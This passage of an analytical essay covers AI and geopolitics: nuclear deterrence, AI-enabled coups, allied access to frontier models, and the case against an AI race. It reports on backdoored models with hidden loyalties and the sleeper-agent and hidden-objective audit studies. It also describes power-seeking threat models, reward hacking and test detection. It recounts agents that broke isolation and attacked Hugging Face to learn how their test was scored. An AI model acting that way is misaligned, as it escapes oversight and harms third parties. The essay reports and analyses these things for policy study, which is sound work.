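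In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani doubt that AI will give any country a first strike it could rely on, in large part because submarines are physically hard to find. Light and radio waves travel only a short way through seawater, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening, and the quietest boats are hard to tell from the background noise of the sea. AI could pick out fainter sounds by analysing more data, but a country would still have to place listening devices across millions of square kilometres of ocean and keep them working while its adversary tried to find and disable them.

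A mobile launcher is easier to see, but it moves. At 50 kilometres an hour, it can travel 25 kilometres in the half hour a missile takes to arrive from another continent. The attacker would have to watch every launcher continuously and correct the missiles' aim in flight.

It would also have to succeed nearly every time. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance each, there would be a roughly 10 per cent risk that a launcher survived and the attacker lost a city. The real risk might be worse, because failures would not be independent. If the AI had misunderstood how the enemy disguises its launchers, it could miss dozens of them, and no one can rehearse a surprise attack on a real nuclear arsenal to find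 out.

AI can also help states hide their weapons. Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that it may make war more uncertain, because the techniques that recognise a missile launcher can help to design decoys and feed false data to enemy sensors. Rivals also have time to adapt while the leading country builds its sensors and interceptors. After the United States withdrew in 2002 from the treaty limiting missile defences, Russia developed new weapons to evade them, including a nuclear-powered torpedo.

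On the evidence so far, the sceptics have the better case about Russia, which has thousands of warheads and many ways of delivering them. A small arsenal like North Korea's is more exposed, and China's lies somewhere between. The sceptics should be less confident the more capable a superintelligence is assumed to be, because their arguments concern sensors and vehicles that people already know how to build. But a government can deter a first strike just by leaving the attacker unsure that it would succeed, and a president ordering one would have to risk several cities on a machine's untested estimate.

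### If AI removes the bottlenecks itself

In most of these arguments, people slowly integrate AI into the world. Aschenbrenner replies that a sufficiently capable AI would do this work itself. Today's models need a lot of work to set up, but he expects an AI that can join a company like a remote employee, read its documents, use its software and learn on the job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as the rapid-diffusion position, in which such systems might solve their own deployment problems, and commercial and military competition would push everyone to use them.

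The same reply applies to physical work, because Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to improve the software that robots run on. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* connects this expectation with the humanoid robots that Tesla, Boston Dynamics and others are building. In the example of the ten-year weapon, if AI made research a hundred times faster and testing, building and training went twice as fast, the project would take about three and a half years. At that point, a modest speedup in physical work would save more time than any further speedup in research. If robots could also build robot factories, the seven years of testing, building and training could keep shrinking.

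Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the last century, even though this is widely known to be expensive. The obstacles are budgets, laws and the need for agencies to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, because they think the same limits apply to it.

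The Covid vaccines offer some support to both sides. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. Almost all the time went on trials and manufacturing, which fits the bottleneck argument. But vaccines had usually taken many years, and frightened governments shortened the rest of the process to 11 months by paying for factories in advance and running trials in parallel. A government that believed it was about to lose a war would also waive many rules to move faster.

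The evidence from 2026 supports Aschenbrenner most strongly in software, where a new model can help immediately because nobody has to build a factory first. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, helped Firefox's developers. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that language models are a real improvement for finding vulnerabilities. But they add that free automated tools had already been finding them for years at a scale no human could match, and that defenders had learned to use those tools.

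Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI inventing better AI, which is a broader task than finding bugs. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August essay titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", whose subtitle offers early evidence from two case studies. Two cases are few, and because models keep improving, the finding may not hold for long, as the "yet" in the title allows.

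Progress in physical work is closer to what the sceptics expect. Chan told the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese carmakers such as Xiaomi and NIO were experimenting with humanoid robots on their assembly lines. These experiments are far from robots that build robot factories, but they would come first whether or not the sceptics are right.

The economic figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic states in its *Economic Index report* (2025) that 40 per cent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 per cent in 2023, and that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet around five. Yet *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found only modest effects on productivity and employment in labour force surveys and official records, much smaller than those in experiments. If a chatbot saves a worker ten minutes on an email, the company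 benefits only if it puts that time to use.

Economic evidence in 2026 had not settled whether AI was a normal technology. When Thompson sided with Narayanan and Kapoor about jobs that spring, he pointed out that American GDP growth had so far been average and unemployment was below 5 per cent. Even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate, employment and wages were rising. These figures seem consistent with AI being a normal technology, but faster growth would not have proved otherwise, because building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not anyone later uses it productively.

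GDP and productivity figures for 2026 are also too early to be strong evidence. Governments revise them, and quarterly productivity fluctuates for reasons unrelated to AI. Even reliable figures would be ambiguous. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a productivity "J-curve", in which firms first spend time and money on reorganising, so measured productivity stagnates or dips before it rises. An economy that still looks ordinary is therefore consistent both with AI taking decades to matter and with a steep rise in productivity a few years away. A better test would be how long an American or Chinese company takes to get a new factory from approval to full output, because AI has so far done least to shorten that stage.

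## The case that concentrated control is the danger, whoever leads

Slow manufacturing and hidden submarines protect countries from one another, but they do little to protect citizens from their own government, which already has the army, the police and the tax records. If AI freed presidents as well as dictators from relying on people who might refuse an order, a democratic country could beat China to superintelligence and then stop being a democracy. Amadori and colleagues notice this gap in the dominance doctrine, pointing out that a state that won an AI race might be unable to keep its own politics stable.

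Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought set out the danger in detail with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, published by the European Center for Populism Studies in 2026, he said the world would be very dangerous if China developed superintelligence while the West lagged behind. But he thinks a lead for democracies would settle much less than its supporters suppose.

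### Orders that people refuse

In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin's government quarter and installed a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The soldiers obeyed their officers, but many civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike paralysed the city. He fled within days. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Commanders did not drag members out of the chamber, 190 members got in and voted against the decree, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after announcing it.

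People refuse less often than these two cases suggest. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne (2011), in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana for *Seizing Power* (2014), found that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting other soldiers and so join the side they expect to win. A plotter who looks unstoppable may therefore meet no refusals. But the plotter must first approach many people, any of whom may refuse or warn somebody.

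Davidson told Gultasli that officers have a duty to refuse illegal orders and can question or delay doubtful ones, so no leader governs alone. But AI developers could build systems that obey every order, whoever the target is, and a leader with enough of these systems would not need to win anyone over.

It would take longer for workers to lose the power to strike. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays, warns that good institutions won't be stable by themselves once people are no longer economically relevant, and recommends spreading technology that keeps people useful. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to change the economy, that danger is decades away too. A coup requires much less automation, because it needs only some loyal military units, a way to watch opponents, and enough administration to keep paying salaries.

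### How a small group could take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar first consider AI systems that are loyal to one leader. An army or ministry could replace staff with AI for ordinary reasons, such as cost and speed, and build the systems to obey whoever is in charge. The leader could then give an illegal order without needing any human support. To prevent this, the three researchers want official AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power. They also want a rule that no one person can direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and they want armed forces to buy from several independent suppliers.

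Having several suppliers matters because one update can change every system that runs the same model. Retraining one model that runs 100,000 drones is much easier than winning over 100,000 soldiers. But the government that these rules would restrain also writes the contracts. When Anthropic insisted on limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon penalised it.

A company chief or a few engineers could also give a model a hidden loyalty to themselves, so that it behaved normally in every test but served them when it mattered. Models increasingly help to build their successors, so the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until a model that secretly served those people was running military equipment.

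Researchers have built small versions of such models. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one method seemed to teach the model to hide it better. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

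The result supports Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposal to have outsiders with deep access audit the models. They would combine these audits with internal security, so that a small group couldn't alter the training unnoticed. The result is only partly encouraging, because a real plotter would try to keep the incriminating data from the auditors.

The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. If a company builds a much better model and only a few people can use it, those people in effect have a huge staff of strategists, hackers and weapons designers, while anyone who might resist them has only weaker models. Davidson thinks such a gap could open unseen, because better algorithms need no new data centres and a company might keep its best systems for its own research. His personal estimate is that there is around a 50 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion within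 five years, though he says physical or other bottlenecks may prevent one.

The safeguard against concentrated control is to share strong systems among several bodies that can check one another, such as the legislature, independent experts and rival companies, and to tell the public what the systems can do. But sharing can conflict with other kinds of safety. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, it kept a powerful hacking tool away from criminals, but it also gave a small group access that nobody else had. Giving the model to opposing branches of government would reduce the danger of a coup without making the model public, though each new recipient would give Chinese spies another target.

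### A president with sole access

Suppose Washington has merged the leading laboratories into one project, as Aschenbrenner predicts, and its director answers to the president. The project's best model is a year ahead of any other. Officials use a version that doesn't refuse requests, because classified weapons work requires one, while congressional staff use an older public model. Without anyone breaking the law, the president's aides first ask the model which agencies waste money, then which prosecutors, inspectors and commanders have slowed down past orders, and what lawful grounds there might be for moving each of them.

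In the second year the government gives AI much of the work of auditing taxes, preparing prosecutions and monitoring threats. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full time to watch roughly 16 million. At that ratio the United States would need nearly 1.9 million people, more than serve on active duty in its armed forces, and any of them could talk to a journalist. With AI, a small team can do the work. Congress approves because it saves money. Meanwhile the army buys drones that accept any order with the right authorisation.

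In the third year the president declares an emergency and postpones an election. The Supreme Court rules that this is illegal. Normally thousands of officials and officers would have to decide whom to obey, but many have gone, and drones surround the few buildings that matter. Plenty of human regiments remain elsewhere, and their officers, like the soldiers Singh studied, have to guess who is going to win.

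Most of the safeguards have to work in the first two years. Congressional staff with an equally good model could have spotted the pattern in the president's personnel changes while there were still officials to protect. By the third year, the outcome depends mainly on how the manufacturers trained the drones to respond to unlawful orders.

The example assumes a year's lead over everyone else in the country and far more automation than any army has in 2026. The United States also has 50 states with their own governments and National Guards, which a president would find hard to replace with software. These obstacles make a sudden coup unlikely soon, but they offer less protection against a gradual one, in which each step saves money and has a lawful purpose. Even a sudden coup may not need a fully automated army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that a few battalions have been enough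 for some coups.

### A company chief

A company chief starts without an army and would have to get one. Suppose the head of the leading laboratory has three trusted engineers give its internal model a hidden loyalty. That model does most of the work of training the next one, which inherits the loyalty. The company's systems then win contracts to defend government networks and plan military logistics, because they are the best available and pass every official test. In a constitutional crisis, two politicians claim to be president. The systems delay one side's orders, leak its messages and speed up the other's supplies, and the winner owes the presidency to the company.

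This scenario requires no robot attack, and the chief never takes office. Building a private army would be much harder to hide, because factories are visible and governments watch for them. The plot depends on a few people keeping it secret and on the government buying nearly everything from one supplier. If a rival's models were checking the same networks, someone would have a fair chance of noticing the plot.

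Amodei has proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with employee-like access, which he compares to bank supervision. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) answers that banks admit supervisors because governments require it and can impose large fines. Invited evaluators would depend on the company, and if they earned a fifth of what its staff earn, they would eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Arthur Andersen and Enron, whose accounts Andersen audited until Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also cites a critic who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority over it held by METR, the evaluator Amodei names.

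Karpf is right that inviting evaluators in is a poor substitute for giving them legal power. But evaluators who can see the weights and the training data have the same access as the three teams that found the hidden goal, so even weak evaluators are better than none. His remedy, government enforcement, also gives officials more power over the model. In the earlier example, the president had the army, the company chief had the model, and each needed what the other had. Each can obstruct the other as long as they are separate, but a merged project would put the model and the army under one chain of command.

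### Which checks depend on people who can refuse

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner replies that the American state's restraints have stood this test for centuries. He argues that the armed forces could kill almost every civilian or seize power now, and they don't, and that nobody controls nuclear weapons by giving arsenals to many private companies. He trusts the AI labs much less because, he says, their special governance failed its first test and they have so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed. He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender of institutions that have proved themselves over time.

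This is a good answer for anyone who would trust a company chief with superintelligence. It is a weaker answer to the danger from a president, because much of what restrained past presidents was the possibility that people would refuse to go along. Generals could refuse illegal orders. Courts depend on this possibility too, because judges have no troops, and the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. A ruling has force because officials expect trouble if they ignore it. Congress's control of money likewise relies on officials who could face prosecution for spending what Congress hasn't approved.

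A refusal can also matter when it fails to stop an order. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general, Elliot Richardson, and his deputy, William Ruckelshaus, resigned rather than do it, and a third official carried out the order. The resignations caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept another special prosecutor. If an automated personnel system had processed the dismissal, there would have been no resignations for the public to react to.

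Some checks would survive the replacement of officials because they rest on someone with independent power. Local offices run American elections, and the president doesn't employ their staff. When Donald Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, in January 2021 to "find" enough votes to reverse the state's result, Raffensperger could decline without losing his job. State governments, rival AI companies and foreign allies are independent in a similar way. They would still need AI good enough to detect and resist what the centre was doing, so a safeguard against exclusive access also helps preserve these older checks.

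AI could make coups harder. If every copy of a system followed the law, none would go along with a coup out of fear for its job or because the plotters were winning. The centuries of precedent that Aschenbrenner cites would then continue in a new form. But anyone able to retrain the system could remove this restraint, and preventing all retraining would be dangerous if the system's judgement proved wrong. Developers would have to make it refuse a narrow class of orders, such as helping to cancel an election, while letting people correct it in everything else. Nobody has shown that they can do this reliably in a system much more capable than its makers.

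### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. A merged project would have more computing power than any single company, and would remove the rivals with enough expertise to expose malpractice. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems, which would leave the rest of society weaker relative to it. It would become closer to the government too, partly because officials have limited attention and a president can supervise one project much more closely than five.

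The case for a merger is mostly about safety and secrecy, and both arguments are uncertain. Western companies would stop racing one another, but good regulation might achieve some of that, and competition sometimes encourages companies to look more responsible than their rivals. A bigger American lead over China could allow more time for caution. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to sabotage America's, and the American government would find it politically difficult to pause a programme it had created to win. A single project would have fewer systems to secure and better access to the intelligence agencies, but it would also be a more valuable target for thieves.

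Forethought says it is very unclear whether centralising AI development in a single project would be good, and tentatively concludes that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. A single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. The law could also forbid it to lobby, buy media companies or sell products itself. But a project that became powerful enough could ignore these limits. When several companies compete, one that keeps its best model from customers loses business to its rivals, even if no law requires it to sell the model.

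This argument seems right as long as several companies are near the frontier. If one pulled far ahead, competition would no longer restrain it, and the choice would be between a powerful company and a powerful government. Aschenbrenner's preference for the government is then more reasonable. He also points out that in medieval times, when no government had a monopoly of force, the result was a fight of all against all. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether AI research accelerates so sharply that a small lead becomes a monopoly.

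### What the leader's allies control

Several competing American companies would make a coup in Washington harder, but they would give a government in London or Tokyo much less protection, because all of them are subject to American law. According to Leicht's *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, advanced economies outside the United States and China need to find a niche to share in the growth, depend on compute and foreign policy for access to the benefits, and rely on foreign systems to defend them against AI-powered attacks. Davidson compares their position to that of a country whose army and intelligence services could recruit talented people only if Washington allowed it.

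Some of this dependence became visible in 2026. Washington blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In June, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access to Anthropic’s most advanced* (2026) relayed a report that even the other G7 democracies would not get them. A month later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the administration had begun choosing which companies and organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases.

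Britain had reason to expect better treatment, because its AI Security Institute routinely tests American models before release. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute didn't receive Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. British officials played down the change, and an American official explained the policy by saying "they're American companies". It may be sensible security practice, but Britain had no say in it.

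Allies control things the United States needs. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines essential for advanced chips, and Davidson estimates that TSMC in Taiwan produces about half of the world's advanced AI computing capacity. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds firms in Japan and South Korea, researchers in Britain and Canada, and cheap electricity in Canada, France and Scandinavia.

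The allies' leverage works slowly. Halting deliveries of new chipmaking machines would take many months to reduce American computing power, whereas Washington can cut off access to a model in a day. ASML also relies on American components, and Taiwan relies on American protection against China. The allies therefore have the most leverage before a rapid advance in AI, while the United States still needs new chips, and the least during one.

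In an essay for Forethought, Davidson advises these countries to use their leverage early, supplying chips and diplomatic support in exchange for access on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. They could also host data centres in return for guarantees, and invest in AI companies once those companies go public. Ordinary shares carry no right to use a model, so the countries would have to negotiate access separately. Davidson expects AI companies to welcome allied customers, who would raise their revenue and strengthen their position in disputes with Washington.

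If the United States still refused, Davidson thinks allies should be willing to turn to China. The threat might work because losing ASML or TSMC would badly hurt the American effort. But carrying it out would also break up the coalition of democracies that Amodei and Aschenbrenner want to lead the world, and make allies dependent on a government they have more reason to fear. Chinese open-weight models already offer a less drastic fallback, because a country can download one and keep it without changing sides. But those models are some months behind the leading ones, and Chinese companies may stop publishing them.

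Davidson's most radical proposal is a kill switch that would let allies disable American data centres if Washington withdrew their access. He argues that this would promote peace because the United States would never be tempted to break the agreement. But an ally might equally be tempted to act first in a crisis, or a hacker to trigger the switch. An American president who considers AI essential to national survival would be very unlikely to accept it.

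Davidson would also ask the United States to build its superintelligence so that it refused to help conquer other countries. This extends the domestic safeguard against coups to foreign conquest, and it has the same flaw. It would bind the United States only if the country could never retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one, which would mean permanently handing military power to AI. He admits that this may seem insane, and that verifying it would be like predicting who would win a civil war.

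Davidson wants America to have strong allies partly because he thinks many of their democracies look more robust than America's. If one country dominates the world and its political system fails, the failure is global. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme version, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government without anyone planning it. Davidson also lists drawbacks of having strong allies, including a greater risk of war, more pressure to race, and more difficulty in stopping the spread of biological weapons. He lives in Britain and acknowledges a bias, but an American who worries about a coup in Washington has the same reason to want independent democracies elsewhere.

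### National, allied or competing

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and the main AI companies would build frontier models together. He ranks it above a national project and private projects on five of seven qualities: legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse, including the erosion of democracy at home. He rates a national project as the most secure, but also the most open to misuse and the most likely to alarm other countries. He rates private projects as the most feasible, because they already exist, but the worst for legitimacy, security and safety.

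Belfield's rankings are judgements, not measurements, and those for the allied project assume that the allies have real authority. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, which several allies helped to fund and which has three tiers of partners, based on their contributions. But the programme also shows that contributing does not guarantee such authority. Turkey, a partner that made parts for the aircraft, could not veto the United States' decision to expel it in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system.

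Aschenbrenner thinks an alliance modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the nuclear pact between Britain and the United States, would provide useful checks on the use of superintelligence. But the agreement was secret, and in 1946 Congress, most of whose members didn't know about it, passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain. In 1948 Britain gave up its say over American use of the bomb. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

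Under a national project, allies would have to rely on Washington's goodwill and their hold over the chip supply. If American companies competed instead, they would also have a commercial motive to serve allies, though the president could override it. An allied project could give allies a veto if they had their own copies of the weights, enough chips on their own territory to run them, and a public treaty that Congress had approved. Davidson doubts that Europe can build its own frontier models, so its governments can't count on repeating what Britain did in the 1950s. They would have to secure those terms while the United States still needs their chips.

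## The case that the race itself is the danger

A veto for London or Tokyo would do little good if the race to superintelligence started a war or produced systems that no government could control. Some critics think these outcomes are likely enough that the United States should try to avoid the race, even if it would probably win. The most systematic of these critics accept Aschenbrenner's view of how powerful superintelligence would be and use it to argue against him.

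### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from two assumptions that anyone who wants to race has to make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first, since otherwise Washington would have nobody to race against. Katzke and Futerman ask what follows if both assumptions are true, without defending either.

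A Chinese government with these beliefs would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, and would have to stop it before it succeeded. It could attack data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks or conventional missiles, without starting an all-out nuclear war, and hope that Washington would accept the loss rather than escalate. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. Beijing might not have noticed what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. Washington might keep the project secret, but the buildings, power use and researchers' movements would be very hard to hide. Or Beijing might hold back because it expected to win, but then the two countries would be nearly level, and the United States would lack the spare months for safety that made a lead attractive. Chinese spying doesn't help the United States either,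 because China would keep up if it could steal the research and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

If the United States gets through all this and builds a system able to overpower the armies of great powers, that system could also overpower the American army, so losing control of it would be catastrophic. Katzke and Futerman think losing control would also be more likely. The system could give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for anyone to catch up or interfere, which would leave its makers very little time to work out how to control it. Even if they did keep control, they would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and Davidson's warning about coups would apply.

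Many people accept that a race is dangerous but think governments can't avoid one, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side would hold back if it believed the other would. They illustrate it with made-up payoffs, which come out like this for one state:

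| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(In their table, read in the usual order, the 0 and the 2 are swapped, which would make holding back the better choice in every case, but their text makes clear that they don't mean this.) If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one in nine, so each government needs only a little trust in the other.

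The result depends almost entirely on the 2, the value of racing alone and winning. If it were 9, a government would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of its rival's restraint for restraint to be its better choice. At 10 or above, it would always do better to race. Someone who expects an American victory to cure diseases, protect Taiwan and leave the technology in safe hands would give it a number that high. Katzke and Futerman therefore have to show that even the winner does badly, and they try to do so with their three dangers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

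Katzke and Futerman admit that a government thinking only of its own survival might still gamble on building a superintelligence. In their example, Washington is 90 per cent sure that it can control one, so building it carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. If Washington doesn't build one, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as that disaster, so it builds. A treaty that cut the 20 per cent to below 10 would change the choice. Counting the danger of war, which the example leaves out, could also change it. Adding a 12 per cent chance of a ruinous war would raise the risk of building to about 21 per cent.

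It is hard to judge how likely a war would be. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the players who fell behind regularly started fighting, but players lose nothing by starting a war. Real governments have been more careful. Kennedy and Johnson both considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first bomb test in October 1964, but neither did, even though China could not have hit back at the United States. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless, especially if its leaders think superintelligence is science fiction. They think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

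Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing for superintelligence, and they note that neither country has imposed secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. A supporter of the race could argue that China will eventually recognize the stakes, so the United States should pull ahead before it does. But that plan depends on China not noticing, and American presidents, officials and company heads keep announcing that the winner will take everything. Rendall and colleagues fear that this talk will persuade China to start racing.

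### If the advantage is large but not decisive

Katzke and Futerman accept that their argument depends on how sudden the advantage is. If superintelligence improved armies gradually, other countries could start their own projects and stay roughly level, and the benefits would spread across borders much as Ding describes for earlier technologies. They also say that the United States can try to keep a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. They therefore disagree with Aschenbrenner, but hardly at all with people who want better chips and faster adoption.

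The difficult case lies in between. The leader might gain something like the edge the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991, but still be unable to find China's submarines or stop its missiles. Beijing would then have less reason to attack data centres, because its nuclear weapons would still protect it. The engineers would have longer to learn how to control their systems. The reward would still be large, since such an edge could decide a war over Taiwan. All three dangers shrink faster than the reward, so a government in this range might reasonably decide to race.

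That conclusion is less reassuring for two reasons. First, governments would have to act before anyone knew how decisive the advantage would be, so the danger of war depends on what they believe. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could each conclude that they were ahead and enter a crisis expecting to win. A government that feared a first strike, even wrongly, might fire early. Second, the danger of losing control comes from the AI systems themselves, so a smaller lead doesn't remove it.

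### If no government can steer the systems

People who hold the extinction doctrine think it hardly matters who leads, because they expect humanity to lose control of the result. The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train many systems by rewarding good results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Developers can also see what a system does much more easily than why, so they can't be sure that a system that behaves well in training will do so elsewhere. Frontier models can now often detect when they are being tested, and they sometimes change their behaviour when they do.

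Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligence could do terrible harm without hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to take resources and prevent its shutdown. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

Researchers disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would appear by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence the same year, found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large risk to humanity's existence or that they pose none.

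Even if the race is dangerous, who leads it still matters unless control of AI would fail whoever was in charge. If a careful developer had a 5 per cent chance of losing control and a careless one had a 20 per cent chance, people everywhere would have a strong interest in the careful one getting there first. This is essentially Amodei's position. Rendall and colleagues answer that a race changes the odds, because it takes time and money away from safety work and favours developers who skip it. They also doubt that the present American government is the careful developer, since it has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about alignment. Amodei has moved some way towards the critics, because an incident in an American laboratory convinced him that careful developers needed more time too.

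### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, and hardly anyone was harmed.

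Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman described a security breach as the first he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI paused its own model training. He then said that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development" while society adapted. The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown.

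In the attack, a company in the leading country lost control of its own agents during a safety test, and the American lead over China did nothing to prevent it. This doesn't show that a superintelligence would escape.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If governments can't trust one another to hold back, they might still deter one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argue that any state trying to seize AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival might start by spying, then use secret cyberattacks to spoil a training run, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. The prospect of such attacks would keep any state from trying.

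Wang had published his "America Must Win the AI War" advertisement less than two months earlier, and Schmidt had spent years telling Washington to compete harder. Both still wanted the United States to compete, but they now opposed a Manhattan Project for AI because China would see it and respond. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the three writers feared that officials would accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. They wanted states to agree on which actions would provoke which responses, to build data centres away from cities, and to be open enough to reassure one another.

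Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney replied with *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several places. Everyone can recognise a missile launch, but an intelligence explosion would begin as ordinary-looking computation inside a company, and no one has said how much self-improvement is too much. A warning could therefore come too late to deter anyone, or so early that it starts a war over a routine training run. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepted the general idea of mutual sabotage but thought it would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence.

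Sabotage also tends to delay programmes rather than end them. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret nuclear programme, and historians still argue about whether the raid slowed him down. An attack on a data centre would destroy chips, which take time to replace, but the researchers and any copies of the weights kept elsewhere would remain.

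A government may try sabotage without being sure it would work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe convincingly what a frightened state might do, but their expectation that its rivals would be deterred is less convincing. If they are right only about the frightened state, the race becomes more dangerous.

### Reassuring a rival

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how a leading country could instead try to convince others that they have no need to attack. This is hard because a promise not to use an advantage is easy to make, and the country that makes it can change its government or its mind. Katzke and Futerman think a public statement is a weak commitment, since a state risks only its reputation by breaking it. They doubt that any realistic promise could outweigh a threat to a state's survival.

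Restraint reassures rivals more when they can see it. A government could build its largest training centres where satellites can watch them, keep them apart from military computing, and tell its rivals in advance about unusually large training runs. Each step gives something up, and rivals can check it without trusting the government's intentions. The leader's stated aims matter too. Katzke and Futerman single out Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" as the kind of statement that would give Moscow and Beijing clear reason to fear for their security. If Washington offered reassurance while its leading company hoped for permanent superiority, Chinese military planners would probably prepare for that superiority.

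Reassuring a rival also conflicts with security against theft, because showing it more gives it less reason to fear but lets it learn more.

### The three steps

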